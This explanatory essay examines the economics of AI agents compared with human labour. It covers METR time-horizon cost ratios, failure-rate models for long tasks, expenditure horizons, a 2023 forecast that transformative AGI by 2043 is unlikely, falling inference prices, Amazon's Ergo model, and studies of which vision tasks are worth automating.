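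### Longer tasks or higher rates

AI can cost more to run because it does larger tasks or because it uses more compute on tasks of the same size, as Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $40. An engineer would cost $120 for the first task and $1,200 for the second, so the AI costs about 3% as much as the engineer in both cases. If the successor instead needs $40 for a one-hour task that the old model could not do, it costs 33% as much as the engineer. Only this second kind of progress must end when AI reaches human cost. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrated the idea with invented data.

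He also objected to the curves Ord had used, which show what an agent has achieved if somebody stops it early. An agent that plans from the start to spend no more than $5 might do better than one stopped after the first $5 of a much longer run. In the discussion that followed in February 2026, Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best performance possible at each budget.

A reply to Ord, posted on the forum LessWrong later in 2026, estimated the cost of individual runs in METR's records from their token counts and the models' prices, then divided each by the cost of a person doing the same task. In successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, recent leading models had a median cost of roughly 3% of the human cost, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

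The reply also put a limit on spending. It defined an affordable horizon as the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

The horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024 with no cost limit, and about as fast with a limit of 1/32 of the cost of human work. For a two-hour task at $120 an hour, that limit is $7.50. Some models could not meet the strictest limits, but enough recent ones did to continue the trend.

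The reply attributes its disagreement with Ord mainly to how he calculates hourly cost. He divides the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, because METR's chart counts a run that goes over budget as a failure and the fitted horizon depends on results at every task length. The budget therefore has to be large enough for some runs on tasks of four hours or more to finish. With a horizon of 1.5 hours, Ord's method gives at least $6.67 an hour. But GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, or about 86 cents an hour for a 1.5-hour task. The reply estimates that the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, and an error that varies so much can also create a false trend.

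This objection is sound. Ord's figure is closer to the amount a client must be willing to risk on each task to get the model's full horizon, and most tasks cost much less. Ord commented on drafts of the reply, and has said his own data are enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

The 3% figure has its own bias because it covers only successful runs, and a model probably succeeds on the tasks that happen to be cheap for it. The bias shows in the cost ratio, which falls as tasks get longer, probably because models complete only the easy long tasks. The reply therefore puts more weight on the trend than on the level. It also repeats the calculation at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, and with failed runs included. Costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail, but there was still no upward trend.

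Both sides have little data on the tasks that matter most. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's set contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models reached in 2025, so the median for one model near its horizon may come from a handful of tasks. The reply also had to assume that half of each run's tokens were input and half output, which are priced differently. Neither weakness explains how a steeply rising cost ratio could look flat, so the reply has the better case on the trend.

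Failed attempts and human checking can raise a client's cost well above 3% of a developer's fee. A two-hour task costs $240 with a human engineer and $7.20 with AI at the 3% rate. If half of the AI's attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs $14.40. If the engineer also spends 24 minutes checking each attempt, at $48 per check, each success costs about $110, or 46% of the human price, with computing still accounting for only $14.40.

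### Tasks beyond the horizon

So far the comparison concerns tasks that a model completes about half the time. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, worked out what happens on longer ones, starting from a hypothesis of Ord's that agents fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through five hours of work, it has a 25% chance of getting through ten and about 6% of getting through twenty. The expected number of attempts at a task of length t is then 2^(t/H), and

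cost ratio = (c/w) × 2^(t/H)

where c is what the agent costs for each hour of human work it attempts, and w is the human wage. An engineer's bill grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's grows exponentially, so at some length the agent becomes more expensive.

Stakenborg assumed a horizon (H) of five hours, a human wage (w) of $150 an hour, and 80 agent steps for each hour of human work. At 22 cents a step, the agent's cost (c) is $17.60 for each hour of human work, about 12% of the wage. The agent and the human cost the same when a task's length is H × log₂(w/c), or 15.5 hours. Halving the price of computing adds only five hours to this limit, while doubling the horizon doubles it. At the reply's 3%, the limit would be about 25 hours. If horizons double every four months, about three months of progress in reliability would raise the limit as much as this fourfold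 cut in price.

The assumption of a constant failure rate did not last long. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

When κ is 1, the rate is constant. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate because every model's κ was significantly below 1. For a given horizon, the new curve predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones. With a five-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, predicted success rises from 0.4% to 5% on 40-hour tasks and falls from 97% to 92% on 15-minute tasks.

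Stakenborg redid the calculation in an update, *On economics of A(S)I agents* (2026). The table gives the resulting cost ratios for a five-hour horizon. The last column includes the cost of a person who spends 20% of the task's length checking each attempt.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Declining rate (κ = 0.7) | Declining rate, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
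| 8 hours | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 16 hours | 1.08 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 24 hours | 3.3 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 40 hours | 30 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 80 hours | 7,700 | 15 | 40 |

The declining rate raises the limit from about 16 hours to 25. Human checking lowers it to about 10, because checking costs $30 for each hour of work, more than the $17.60 for computing. Stakenborg concludes that human checking is the main obstacle to automating long tasks, and that work with cheap automatic checks, such as code with a good set of tests, will become economical to automate first.

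These limits change quickly. METR's March 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 raises the limit with checking from about 10 hours to 25. The figures for long tasks are also the least certain, because there are few measurements of them. Much useful work requires a model to succeed 99% of the time. Hamilton's curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the task lengths they give for that success rate differ by a factor of 20.

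The curves are also a weak basis for estimating retries, because they describe success across many different tasks, while the number of retries depends on an agent's chance of success when it repeats the same task. If failures come mainly from tasks that an agent cannot do at all, retrying is worse value than the table shows. But if a failed attempt leaves a payment site nine tenths finished, a developer can complete it, and the table is too pessimistic.

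Clients can also avoid many retries by splitting the work. At a constant failure rate and a five-hour horizon, a 24-hour task takes 28 attempts on average, or about 670 hours of work. Split into twelve two-hour pieces, each checked before the next begins, the same task takes about 32 hours. But someone has to define the pieces and fit them together, and an agent working on the seventh may lack information that only came up during the second. A payment site splits fairly easily into pages and functions, but the decision about how its parts should work together is harder to divide.

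### Why AI bills can exceed salaries

Some companies spend more on AI than on staff, even if AI does a task for a few per cent of what a person costs. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) collects several cases. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April, and a few heavy users elsewhere had bills of more than $150,000 a month.

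A bill is the cost of each task multiplied by the number of tasks. If AI costs 3% as much as a human per task, an engineer whose AI bill equals a salary is paying for attempts at the work of about 33 engineers. That is possible because engineers run several agents at once, and the agents work quickly and through the night. Much of this work would never have gone to a person. For example, a developer with cheap agents may have them try five designs for a payment site and keep only one.

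The largest bills are harder to explain in this way. If agents did an hour's worth of human work for $3.60, which is 3% of $120, then $150,000 a month would pay for about 42,000 hours, the work of some 260 people. One user is unlikely to get that much useful work from agents, so either the real cost per task is far above 3% of the human cost, or much of the spending produces nothing of value. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas an agent at a large company may have to read a lot of existing code before it can change anything, and the company pays for every token it reads.

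Employers also encourage waste. Meta bases performance reviews partly on how much AI employees use, and some engineers compete over their token counts, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". An engineer who gains status from a large bill has little reason to choose a cheaper model or to stop an agent that is making no progress.

Some of the cases aren't evidence about cost per task. Catanzaro's team develops neural networks, so its computing costs may include training and experiments as well as agents that write code. Uber's overspending shows that its engineers used more AI than the company had planned, which could happen whether AI costs more or less than staff for the same work. To find out whether agents are cheaper than staff, a company would have to add the cost of staff time spent checking the work to its AI bill and divide the total by the amount of work accepted, but none of these reports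 includes that calculation.

### When more money does not help

For some work, spending more on an AI agent brings little further success even before the agent matches what a person can do. The expenditure horizon, measured in METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), is the dollar budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers wages, tokens and experiments, which are expensive in AI research.

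METR tried the expenditure horizon measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Estimates from two leading contributors implied that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then had AI agents try to improve on a March 2026 record in six runs, which cost up to about $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 buys an improvement of about 4%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were at most about $3,300, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

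Even if an agent does better than a person with $1,000, running it ten times doesn't bring ten times the benefit, because later runs tend to look for the same kinds of improvement as the first. METR compares this to picking apples when the agent can reach only the lower branches. The agent picks those apples more cheaply than a person would, but once they are gone, more spending brings in very little. Cheaper computing would do little to change this. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents ran them wastefully but doubts that fixing this would raise the largest speed-up they achieved.

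The human estimate is rough, and the test covers only agents working alone. A researcher who gives an agent the easier work and does the rest might do better than either alone. Testing this would require comparing researchers with and without AI help, an experiment METR considers difficult to organise.

The study also leaves out newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average. These savings make each improvement cheaper, but the expenditure horizon won't grow much unless the newer models also find improvements that earlier ones missed.

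## How long an expensive ability stays expensive

If a laboratory's system can build a payment site for $600,000 and a developer charges $6,000, clients will want to know how long it will take for the system to become as cheap as the developer. This delay is the time between the first demonstration of an ability, whatever it cost, and its availability at human cost. If the cost falls by the same factor every year,

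delay in years = log(starting cost ratio) / log(yearly factor by which cost falls)

The payment site starts at 100 times human cost, so the delay is two years if costs fall tenfold each year. An ability that starts at 1,000 times human cost takes three years at that rate, about six if costs fall threefold each year, and about 20 if they halve every two years. The starting ratio matters much more when costs fall slowly. A tenfold error in that ratio changes the delay by one year if costs fall tenfold each year, but by almost seven years if they halve every two years.

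An AI ability that costs less than a person when it first appears is affordable without delay. AI Impacts observed that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests that delays will be short. But it warned against relying on this, because an early human-level system might cost far more per hour and also work much more slowly, which would further raise its cost relative to a person's.

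The formula also leaves out costs that do not fall. If a client pays $1,000 to have the payment site checked, computing has to fall to $5,000 for the total to match the developer's $6,000 fee, which adds only a month to the two years. If checking costs more than $6,000, the system will always cost more than the developer, even if computing becomes free.

### A forecast with a long delay

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argue that expensive abilities may stay expensive for decades. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had studied semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest in which Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They set human cost at $25 an hour, which is more than about 90% of the world's workers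 earn. The $25 has to cover running costs, a share of training costs and, for physical work, a robot body. They call AI "transformative AGI" if it meets this standard and is already in wide use.

They list ten things that must happen by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
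| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

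Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Leaving out the price step, the least likely of the ten, raises the result to about 2.5%, and leaving out robots as well raises it to about 4%. A few expensive systems would also not need a massive expansion of chip and power production, and removing that step too gives 9%. By these figures, AGI at any cost is more than 20 times as likely by 2043 as AGI cheap and plentiful enough to do most of the world's work.

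Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and likely to come eventually, so their forecast is mostly about delay. Using the same method, they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41% and raise the probability of the price step to 75%.

### A million dollars an hour

The price step starts from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, near the top of Carlsmith's range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach it by raising the more common figure of about 10^15. They add about three orders of magnitude because, in one study, reproducing a single neuron's signals took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. They add two more because a neuron fires about once a second but could fire 100 times in that second, and they assume that it also computes when it does not fire.

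The H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip in 2023, performed about 10^15 useful operations a second. They assumed a very large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. At that price, a system that needed as much computation as a brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run, or 10,000 to 100,000 times their limit.

The amount of computation a dollar buys had been growing by about 26% a year. At that rate, a cost of $2.5 million would take 50 years to fall to $25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-effective by 2043, and they considered electricity an even harder problem. The power for a million H100s would cost about $100,000 an hour, and they saw no prospect of the energy used per operation falling far enough. They concluded that if AGI became cheap by 2043, the reason would almost certainly be that it needed far less computation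 than a brain.

They gave equal probability to ten levels of computing power it might need, from 10^16 FLOP per second or less to 10^25 or more, and combined these with a range of hardware forecasts. The 16% is the share of combinations that cost less than $25 an hour. Including those that cost exactly $25 would raise the share to about 25%.

The whole delay in this calculation comes from the high estimate of the brain's computation. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, running an AGI would have cost only $2.50 an hour in 2023, and there would be no wait once somebody knew how to build it. Critics also pointed out that artificial networks already matched people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the high estimate implies. Self-driving cars used about 10^14 FLOP per second. If driving takes one hundredth of the brain,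 the high estimate implies they should need at least 10,000 times as much.

Sanders replied that the brain was only a starting point, with a wide margin on either side, and that self-driving cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The product of all ten steps would still be below 1%.

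He also conceded that, in hindsight, the paper should have modelled how quickly AGI's computing needs would decline, because they are not fixed. This concession matters more for the delay. The paper allows for great uncertainty about how much computation AGI will need in 2043, but it projects steady yearly improvement only in hardware.

### Are there really ten steps?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one fully accounts for the steps before it. If two events each have a 50% chance, the chance of both happening is 25% when they are unrelated, but 50% when a single cause would bring about both. Better algorithms are such a cause because they would both make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips the world needs.

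Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that the steps are strongly connected and say their estimates allow for this. They would have given the expansion of chip production a much lower chance than 46% if they had not assumed that AGI was already cheap. Critics doubted that they had allowed for these connections consistently. The 70% chance of avoiding war, for instance, is based in large part on the risk that China invades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But a world that had massively expanded chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan.

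The list also includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. A race between countries, an investment boom or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AGI might bring transformative AGI by 2043 even if the world had not been on course for it. One critic gave each of these a 5% chance of doing so, which raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the total is still more than 3%. These percentages are guesses, as are many of the ten in the paper. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers. Because adding three unlikely events can raise the forecast eightfold, it does not support a firm "less than 1%".

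### Whether expensive AGI would make itself cheaper

An AGI that costs too much for ordinary work might still do research that lowers its own cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this would make it affordable much sooner. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers help engineers design better computers, but progress stayed gradual in both cases. They also argue that research is short of money rather than clever people. Millions of clever people do other things because nobody pays them to work on AI, so an AGI that costs as much as a person would give a company little that it could not get by hiring people.

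This argument is strong while the cost ratio is high. For the price of one AGI at $1 million an hour, a company could employ 10,000 researchers at $100 an hour, so it would use the AGI only for problems those researchers could not solve. The argument is weaker when the ratio is close to one. Unlike a new employee, an AGI can work day and night, and a company can copy it in minutes and pass on what one copy learns to the others. AGI would therefore mainly speed up the last part of the fall in cost. If an ability starts at 1,000 times human cost and costs fall tenfold a year, doubling the pace of the last tenfold fall shortens the delay from 3 years to 2.5.

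AI that is cheap but uneven in ability can speed up research before any AGI exists. Sanders expected such tools to continue the gradual acceleration that computers had already brought. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests a larger effect. The supply of chips for experiments may still limit the speedup, as Sanders also argued.

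### How fast prices have fallen

To measure how quickly an ability gets cheaper, researchers choose a score on a test and track the lowest price at which any model reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six tests over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls all came in the most recent year, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last. In its December 2025 summary of the series, Epoch AI reported that the price per token at equal performance had dropped by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025.

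A lower price per token would not help if cheap models needed many more tokens. Epoch AI therefore compared the cost of running whole tests and found that it had fallen at a similar rate to the price per token, according to a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words. In the case with the largest difference, the cost of the test fell by a factor of 200 per year, while the price per token fell by a factor of 400.

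Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23 a year on the harder AIME 2024. Epoch AI's reply to Ord on reinforcement learning uses a general figure of 5 to 10 times a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). The table shows how long an ability that starts at 1,000 times human cost would take to reach human cost at each of these rates.

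| Measure | Yearly factor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest fall | 900 | 1.0 years |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40 | 1.9 years |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 | 24.5 | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest fall | 9 | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI's reply to Ord | 5 to 10 | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 3.23 | 5.9 years |
| Better hardware alone | 1.26 | 30 years |

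With hardware improvements alone, an expensive ability would take decades to become affordable, but every measure that includes better models gives less than six years. However, most of the abilities in these studies were already cheap at the start, since answering a science question costs very little. Costs might fall at a different rate for an ability that starts out far more expensive than human work.

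OpenAI's o3, for example, could solve ARC-AGI puzzles, but by the lowest estimate it cost 600 times as much as a human did. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro cost 2.4 times as much as a human, a 250-fold fall. If the cost then fell tenfold a year, it would match the human's in less than five months. But ARC-AGI was a famous test that many developers were trying to beat, so abilities that get less attention may take longer to become cheap.

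Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast looks too pessimistic about price. They expected early AGI to be "extremely expensive and frustratingly unreliable". So far, AI's software work has been unreliable but cheap, with successful runs costing about 3% as much as human work. This does not test their estimate for robots, and the full forecast runs until 2043. In 2023, Sanders also predicted that no AI would be able to do all of his job at OpenAI by 2030, which can be checked sooner. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027.

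### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Prices fall largely because smaller models, which need less computation per token, become able to do what only large ones could do before. This comes from better training data and methods, and from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher).

The developer runs the teacher on many tasks, then trains the student on the teacher's answers. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can also supply the probability it gave each possible next word, so the student learns more from each example. On tasks such as programming, the developer can also test the teacher's solutions and keep only those that work. Kim and colleagues trained their small model this way, on text generated by an ensemble.

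Distillation is one reason for the delay, since someone has to pay for an expensive teacher model before anyone can train a cheap student model from it. Distillation can also make the delay look shorter than it is. A student may match its teacher on the kinds of task it was trained on but do much worse on others, so the price of reaching a given test score can fall more than the price of the underlying ability.

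Companies have also found cheaper ways to run a given model. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, but if it handles requests from 50 users together, one fetch serves all 50. They also store the results of processing a long document so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. Savings from different sources multiply, so if a new model is four times smaller, serving it is 1.5 times as efficient and hardware improves by 26%, the cost falls by a factor of about 7.6.

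Prices can fall faster than costs when competition reduces profits. *Open-weight* models increase competition because anyone can download their parameters and run them, so many companies can sell access to the same model. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices for models with open licences fell more slowly and evenly than prices across the whole market. It suggests that around May 2024, cheap open models may have forced developers of proprietary models to charge less for their next ones. Price cuts of this kind end when profits run out, so the slower trend among open models is probably a better guide when an ability will take several years to become affordable.

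### Why the best model can cost more

The price of using the best available model can rise even as each ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests came only from using more expensive models. New models may be larger or write much longer reasoning, and their developers can charge more until a rival catches up.

Suppose the best model this year does a one-hour task for $4. Next year, a smaller model does the same task for 40 cents, while the new best model does a ten-hour task for $40. That year, a client who always gives the best model the hardest work it can do pays ten times as much per task, but a client who only needs the one-hour task pays a tenth as much. Ord's rising hourly costs concern clients like the first. Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive to use at first, but doubts that it stays expensive.

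As long as new abilities start out expensive, there will be a gap between what is possible and what is affordable, even if each ability soon becomes cheap. If each ability takes a year to become affordable and time horizons double every four months, the longest affordable task will be about an eighth as long as the longest possible one. On METR's tasks the gap seems to be much smaller, because recent models did most of them for far less than a human would cost from the start.

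### Amazon's Ergo

In December 2026, Amazon joined the competition to sell much cheaper AI to businesses, as Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reported. It released an open-weight model called Ergo, along with a new computing system meant to lower costs. Amazon charges $1 for a million tokens of input and $3 for a million tokens of output, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Amazon (2026) published these scores, out of 100, for Ergo, Opus 5.5 and the earlier Opus 4.8:

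| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 45.6 |
| Amazon's own programming tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 40.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 9.0 |

Ergo beats Opus 4.8 on all four tests, so a company can now get better performance than Opus 4.8's at Ergo's low prices. Ergo and Opus 5.5 are about equal on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but Opus 5.5 is far ahead on the others. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) also reports that Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% on another programming test, FrontierSWE v2, while Ergo scored 31.5%. Someone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that Opus 5.5's ability had already become several times cheaper.

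On a test made up of tasks from Amazon's businesses, the company's Ergo model cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo succeeded less often, so each success cost about an eighth as much. The test is useful evidence because Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, though tasks from its own businesses may suit its model.

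The saving can disappear once a person has to check the work. Suppose an attempt at one page of the payment site costs $3 with Opus 5.5 and 30 cents with Ergo, each succeeds as often as it did on Amazon's tasks, and a developer charges $20 to check each attempt. A working page then costs about $27 with Opus 5.5 and $31 with Ergo. Ergo is cheaper only if each check costs less than about $8.60.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien found a smaller saving on a real job. Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, and Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents, depending on charges that Bien could not see. That made Ergo three to five times cheaper, rather than ten. Ergo produced 20 verified links, compared with 32 from Opus 5.5, and followed the requested format less closely. Bien judged Opus 5.5 worth the higher price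 for this job. Ergo saved at most 83 cents, which would pay for 25 seconds of a person's time at $120 an hour.

### When chips are scarce

Prices could also fall more slowly, or even rise, if demand for chips grows faster than supply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to the chip shortage that began in 2020, when carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue but chip companies still needed about three years to catch up. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so supply responds slowly to high prices.

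A single rise in chip prices would lengthen the delay only slightly. If better models and software cut the computation needed for a task fivefold each year, a one-time doubling of the price of computing would add about five months. A shortage that kept getting worse would lengthen it more. If the price of computing doubled every year, the cost of the task would fall only 2.5-fold each year, and an ability that started at 1,000 times what a human costs would take about 7.5 years to match the human's cost instead of 4.3.

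## General systems, specialised parts and partial automation

Even if an AI system can do a job more cheaply than a person, a client may choose a still cheaper alternative. A client who wants a payment site could give the whole job to a general agent, a model that plans and carries out the work by itself. The client could also use a modular system, which combines specialised models with ordinary software and perhaps some human work, or pay a developer who uses AI for part of the job. Knowing that a general model can build the site isn't enough to predict which option the client will choose.

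Suppose a developer charges $6,000 to build a website alone, or $3,000 with an AI assistant. A general agent builds one for $2,000, including checking. A modular system costs $150,000 to set up, because someone has to train a small model to adapt standard payment software, but each site then costs $500. A client who needs one site would choose the agent, while an agency that builds 500 would choose the modular system, at an average of $800 each. A bank might prefer the developer with an assistant if the agent's mistakes would cost it more than $1,000 a site.

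The break-even scale is the number of jobs at which a system's average cost equals the cost of the alternative:

break-even scale = F / (w − v)

F is the fixed cost of setting up the system, v is the cost of each job after that, and w is the alternative's cost per job. The modular system breaks even with the unaided developer at about 27 sites, but doesn't break even with the general agent until 100.

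### Which tasks are worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much work computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, could profitably take over. It counted a task only if a vision system could do it as accurately as workers and at lower cost. Earlier studies counted "exposed" tasks, meaning those that AI might be able to do.

The researchers searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and found 414 in private businesses outside farming that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years.

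| Cost | Depends on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Assumed to be the same for every task | $1,765,000 to build, then $242,840 a year |
| Data and training | Required accuracy and complexity of the task | Varies, and recurs when the system needs retraining |
| Running | Amount of work | At most 40 cents per hour of human work replaced |

The study's example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. At the study's 5% discount rate, five years of savings are worth about $65,000 today. Engineering alone would cost $2.9 million, though running the system would cost only about $240 a year. The bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering, and more to cover data and training.

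Like the bakery, most businesses have exposed tasks that are not worth automating. Of all jobs in the businesses studied, 36% included at least one exposed task, but only 8% included one worth automating. Measured by pay, 23% of exposed work was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Changing any single cost assumption raised the share of exposed work worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. With free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. As costs fall, more tasks become worth automating, but only slowly, because the value of a task varies so much between firms. Some tasks would not justify a $1,000 system, and others would justify a $100 million one. If systems had become 50% cheaper every year from 2022, it would still have taken until 2026 for half of exposed work to be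 worth automating.

The estimates are least certain for tasks that need very accurate systems. About 40% of the tasks required an accuracy above 95%, where the researchers had no cost data and had to extrapolate. Their measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations from 2010 to 2020, hardly more than the 10.7% explained by the best earlier measure.

Fixed costs matter less when many firms share a system. If one system did each task for the whole American economy, 88% of exposed work would be worth automating. But a supplier would have to persuade thousands of firms to buy it, and some would refuse to share the data needed to train it. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may fail to find cancer in ultrasound images, even though the database treats both as one task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same group, warns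 that high fixed costs could leave some markets with only one supplier.

### Automating part of a task

A firm doesn't have to choose between replacing its workers on a task and leaving the task as it is. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms in their model choose how accurate a vision system to build, with people doing whatever the system cannot. The firm minimises

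total cost = [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r)] × W + κ

W is the cost of the task when people do all of it, δ is the share of the work that is visual, r is the share of the visual work that AI takes over, and κ is the cost of the AI system. A more accurate system raises both r and κ.

To calculate r, the researchers used entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the system classifies it, and H_req is the uncertainty left when a worker does the job to the usual standard. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into good and faulty, which are equally common, so the initial uncertainty is 0.69. If the inspector normally reduces it to 0.10 and the AI reduces it to 0.20, r is 0.83 and the AI saves 83% of the labour. If the AI also reduced it to 0.10, r would be 1 and the inspector would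 have nothing left to do.

This calculation assumes that work time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Psychologists have found this relationship in quick choices and in reading, but it may not hold for longer work. A radiologist who learns that a scan is probably normal may still have to examine all of it. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. In later theoretical work, some of the same economists favour giving the AI the cases it is confident about and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

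To estimate the resources needed for greater accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an existing vision model further in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the number of images and the model's size. They fitted a scaling law with separate terms for data, training steps and parameters. For a task with 500 categories, halving the error due to too little training takes about four times as many steps, and halving the error due to too small a model takes about seven times as many parameters. Doing both takes about 27 times the training compute.

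The gains from better systems get smaller as more of the labour is automated. On a task with two categories, a small system saved 80% of the visual labour, while one with four times the data and 100 times the training compute saved 91%. The same change helped more on a task with 500 categories, where it raised the saving from 35% to 75%. Automating the last tenth of the labour costs a firm far more than automating the first tenth but is worth no more, so the firm may do best to automate 90% and keep an inspector for the difficult images.

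The researchers combined these costs with a survey of 3,778 people about required accuracy and with estimates of each task's complexity, which GPT-4o produced and five researchers checked. They found that firms building their own systems would automate 10.8% of exposed work, measured by pay. Partial automation would account for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4.

This is less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, which is surprising because adding the option of partial automation should only make AI more attractive. Both studies start from essentially the same list of tasks, but the later one uses new estimates of the cost of accuracy and the number of separate decisions per task. The difference suggests that neither percentage is precise.

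Sharing a system makes a much larger difference. If all the firms in an industry group share one, the share of exposed work worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares it, the figure reaches 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. When enough users share the cost, the last tenth of the labour is usually worth automating too. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this mainly for firms that build systems alone.

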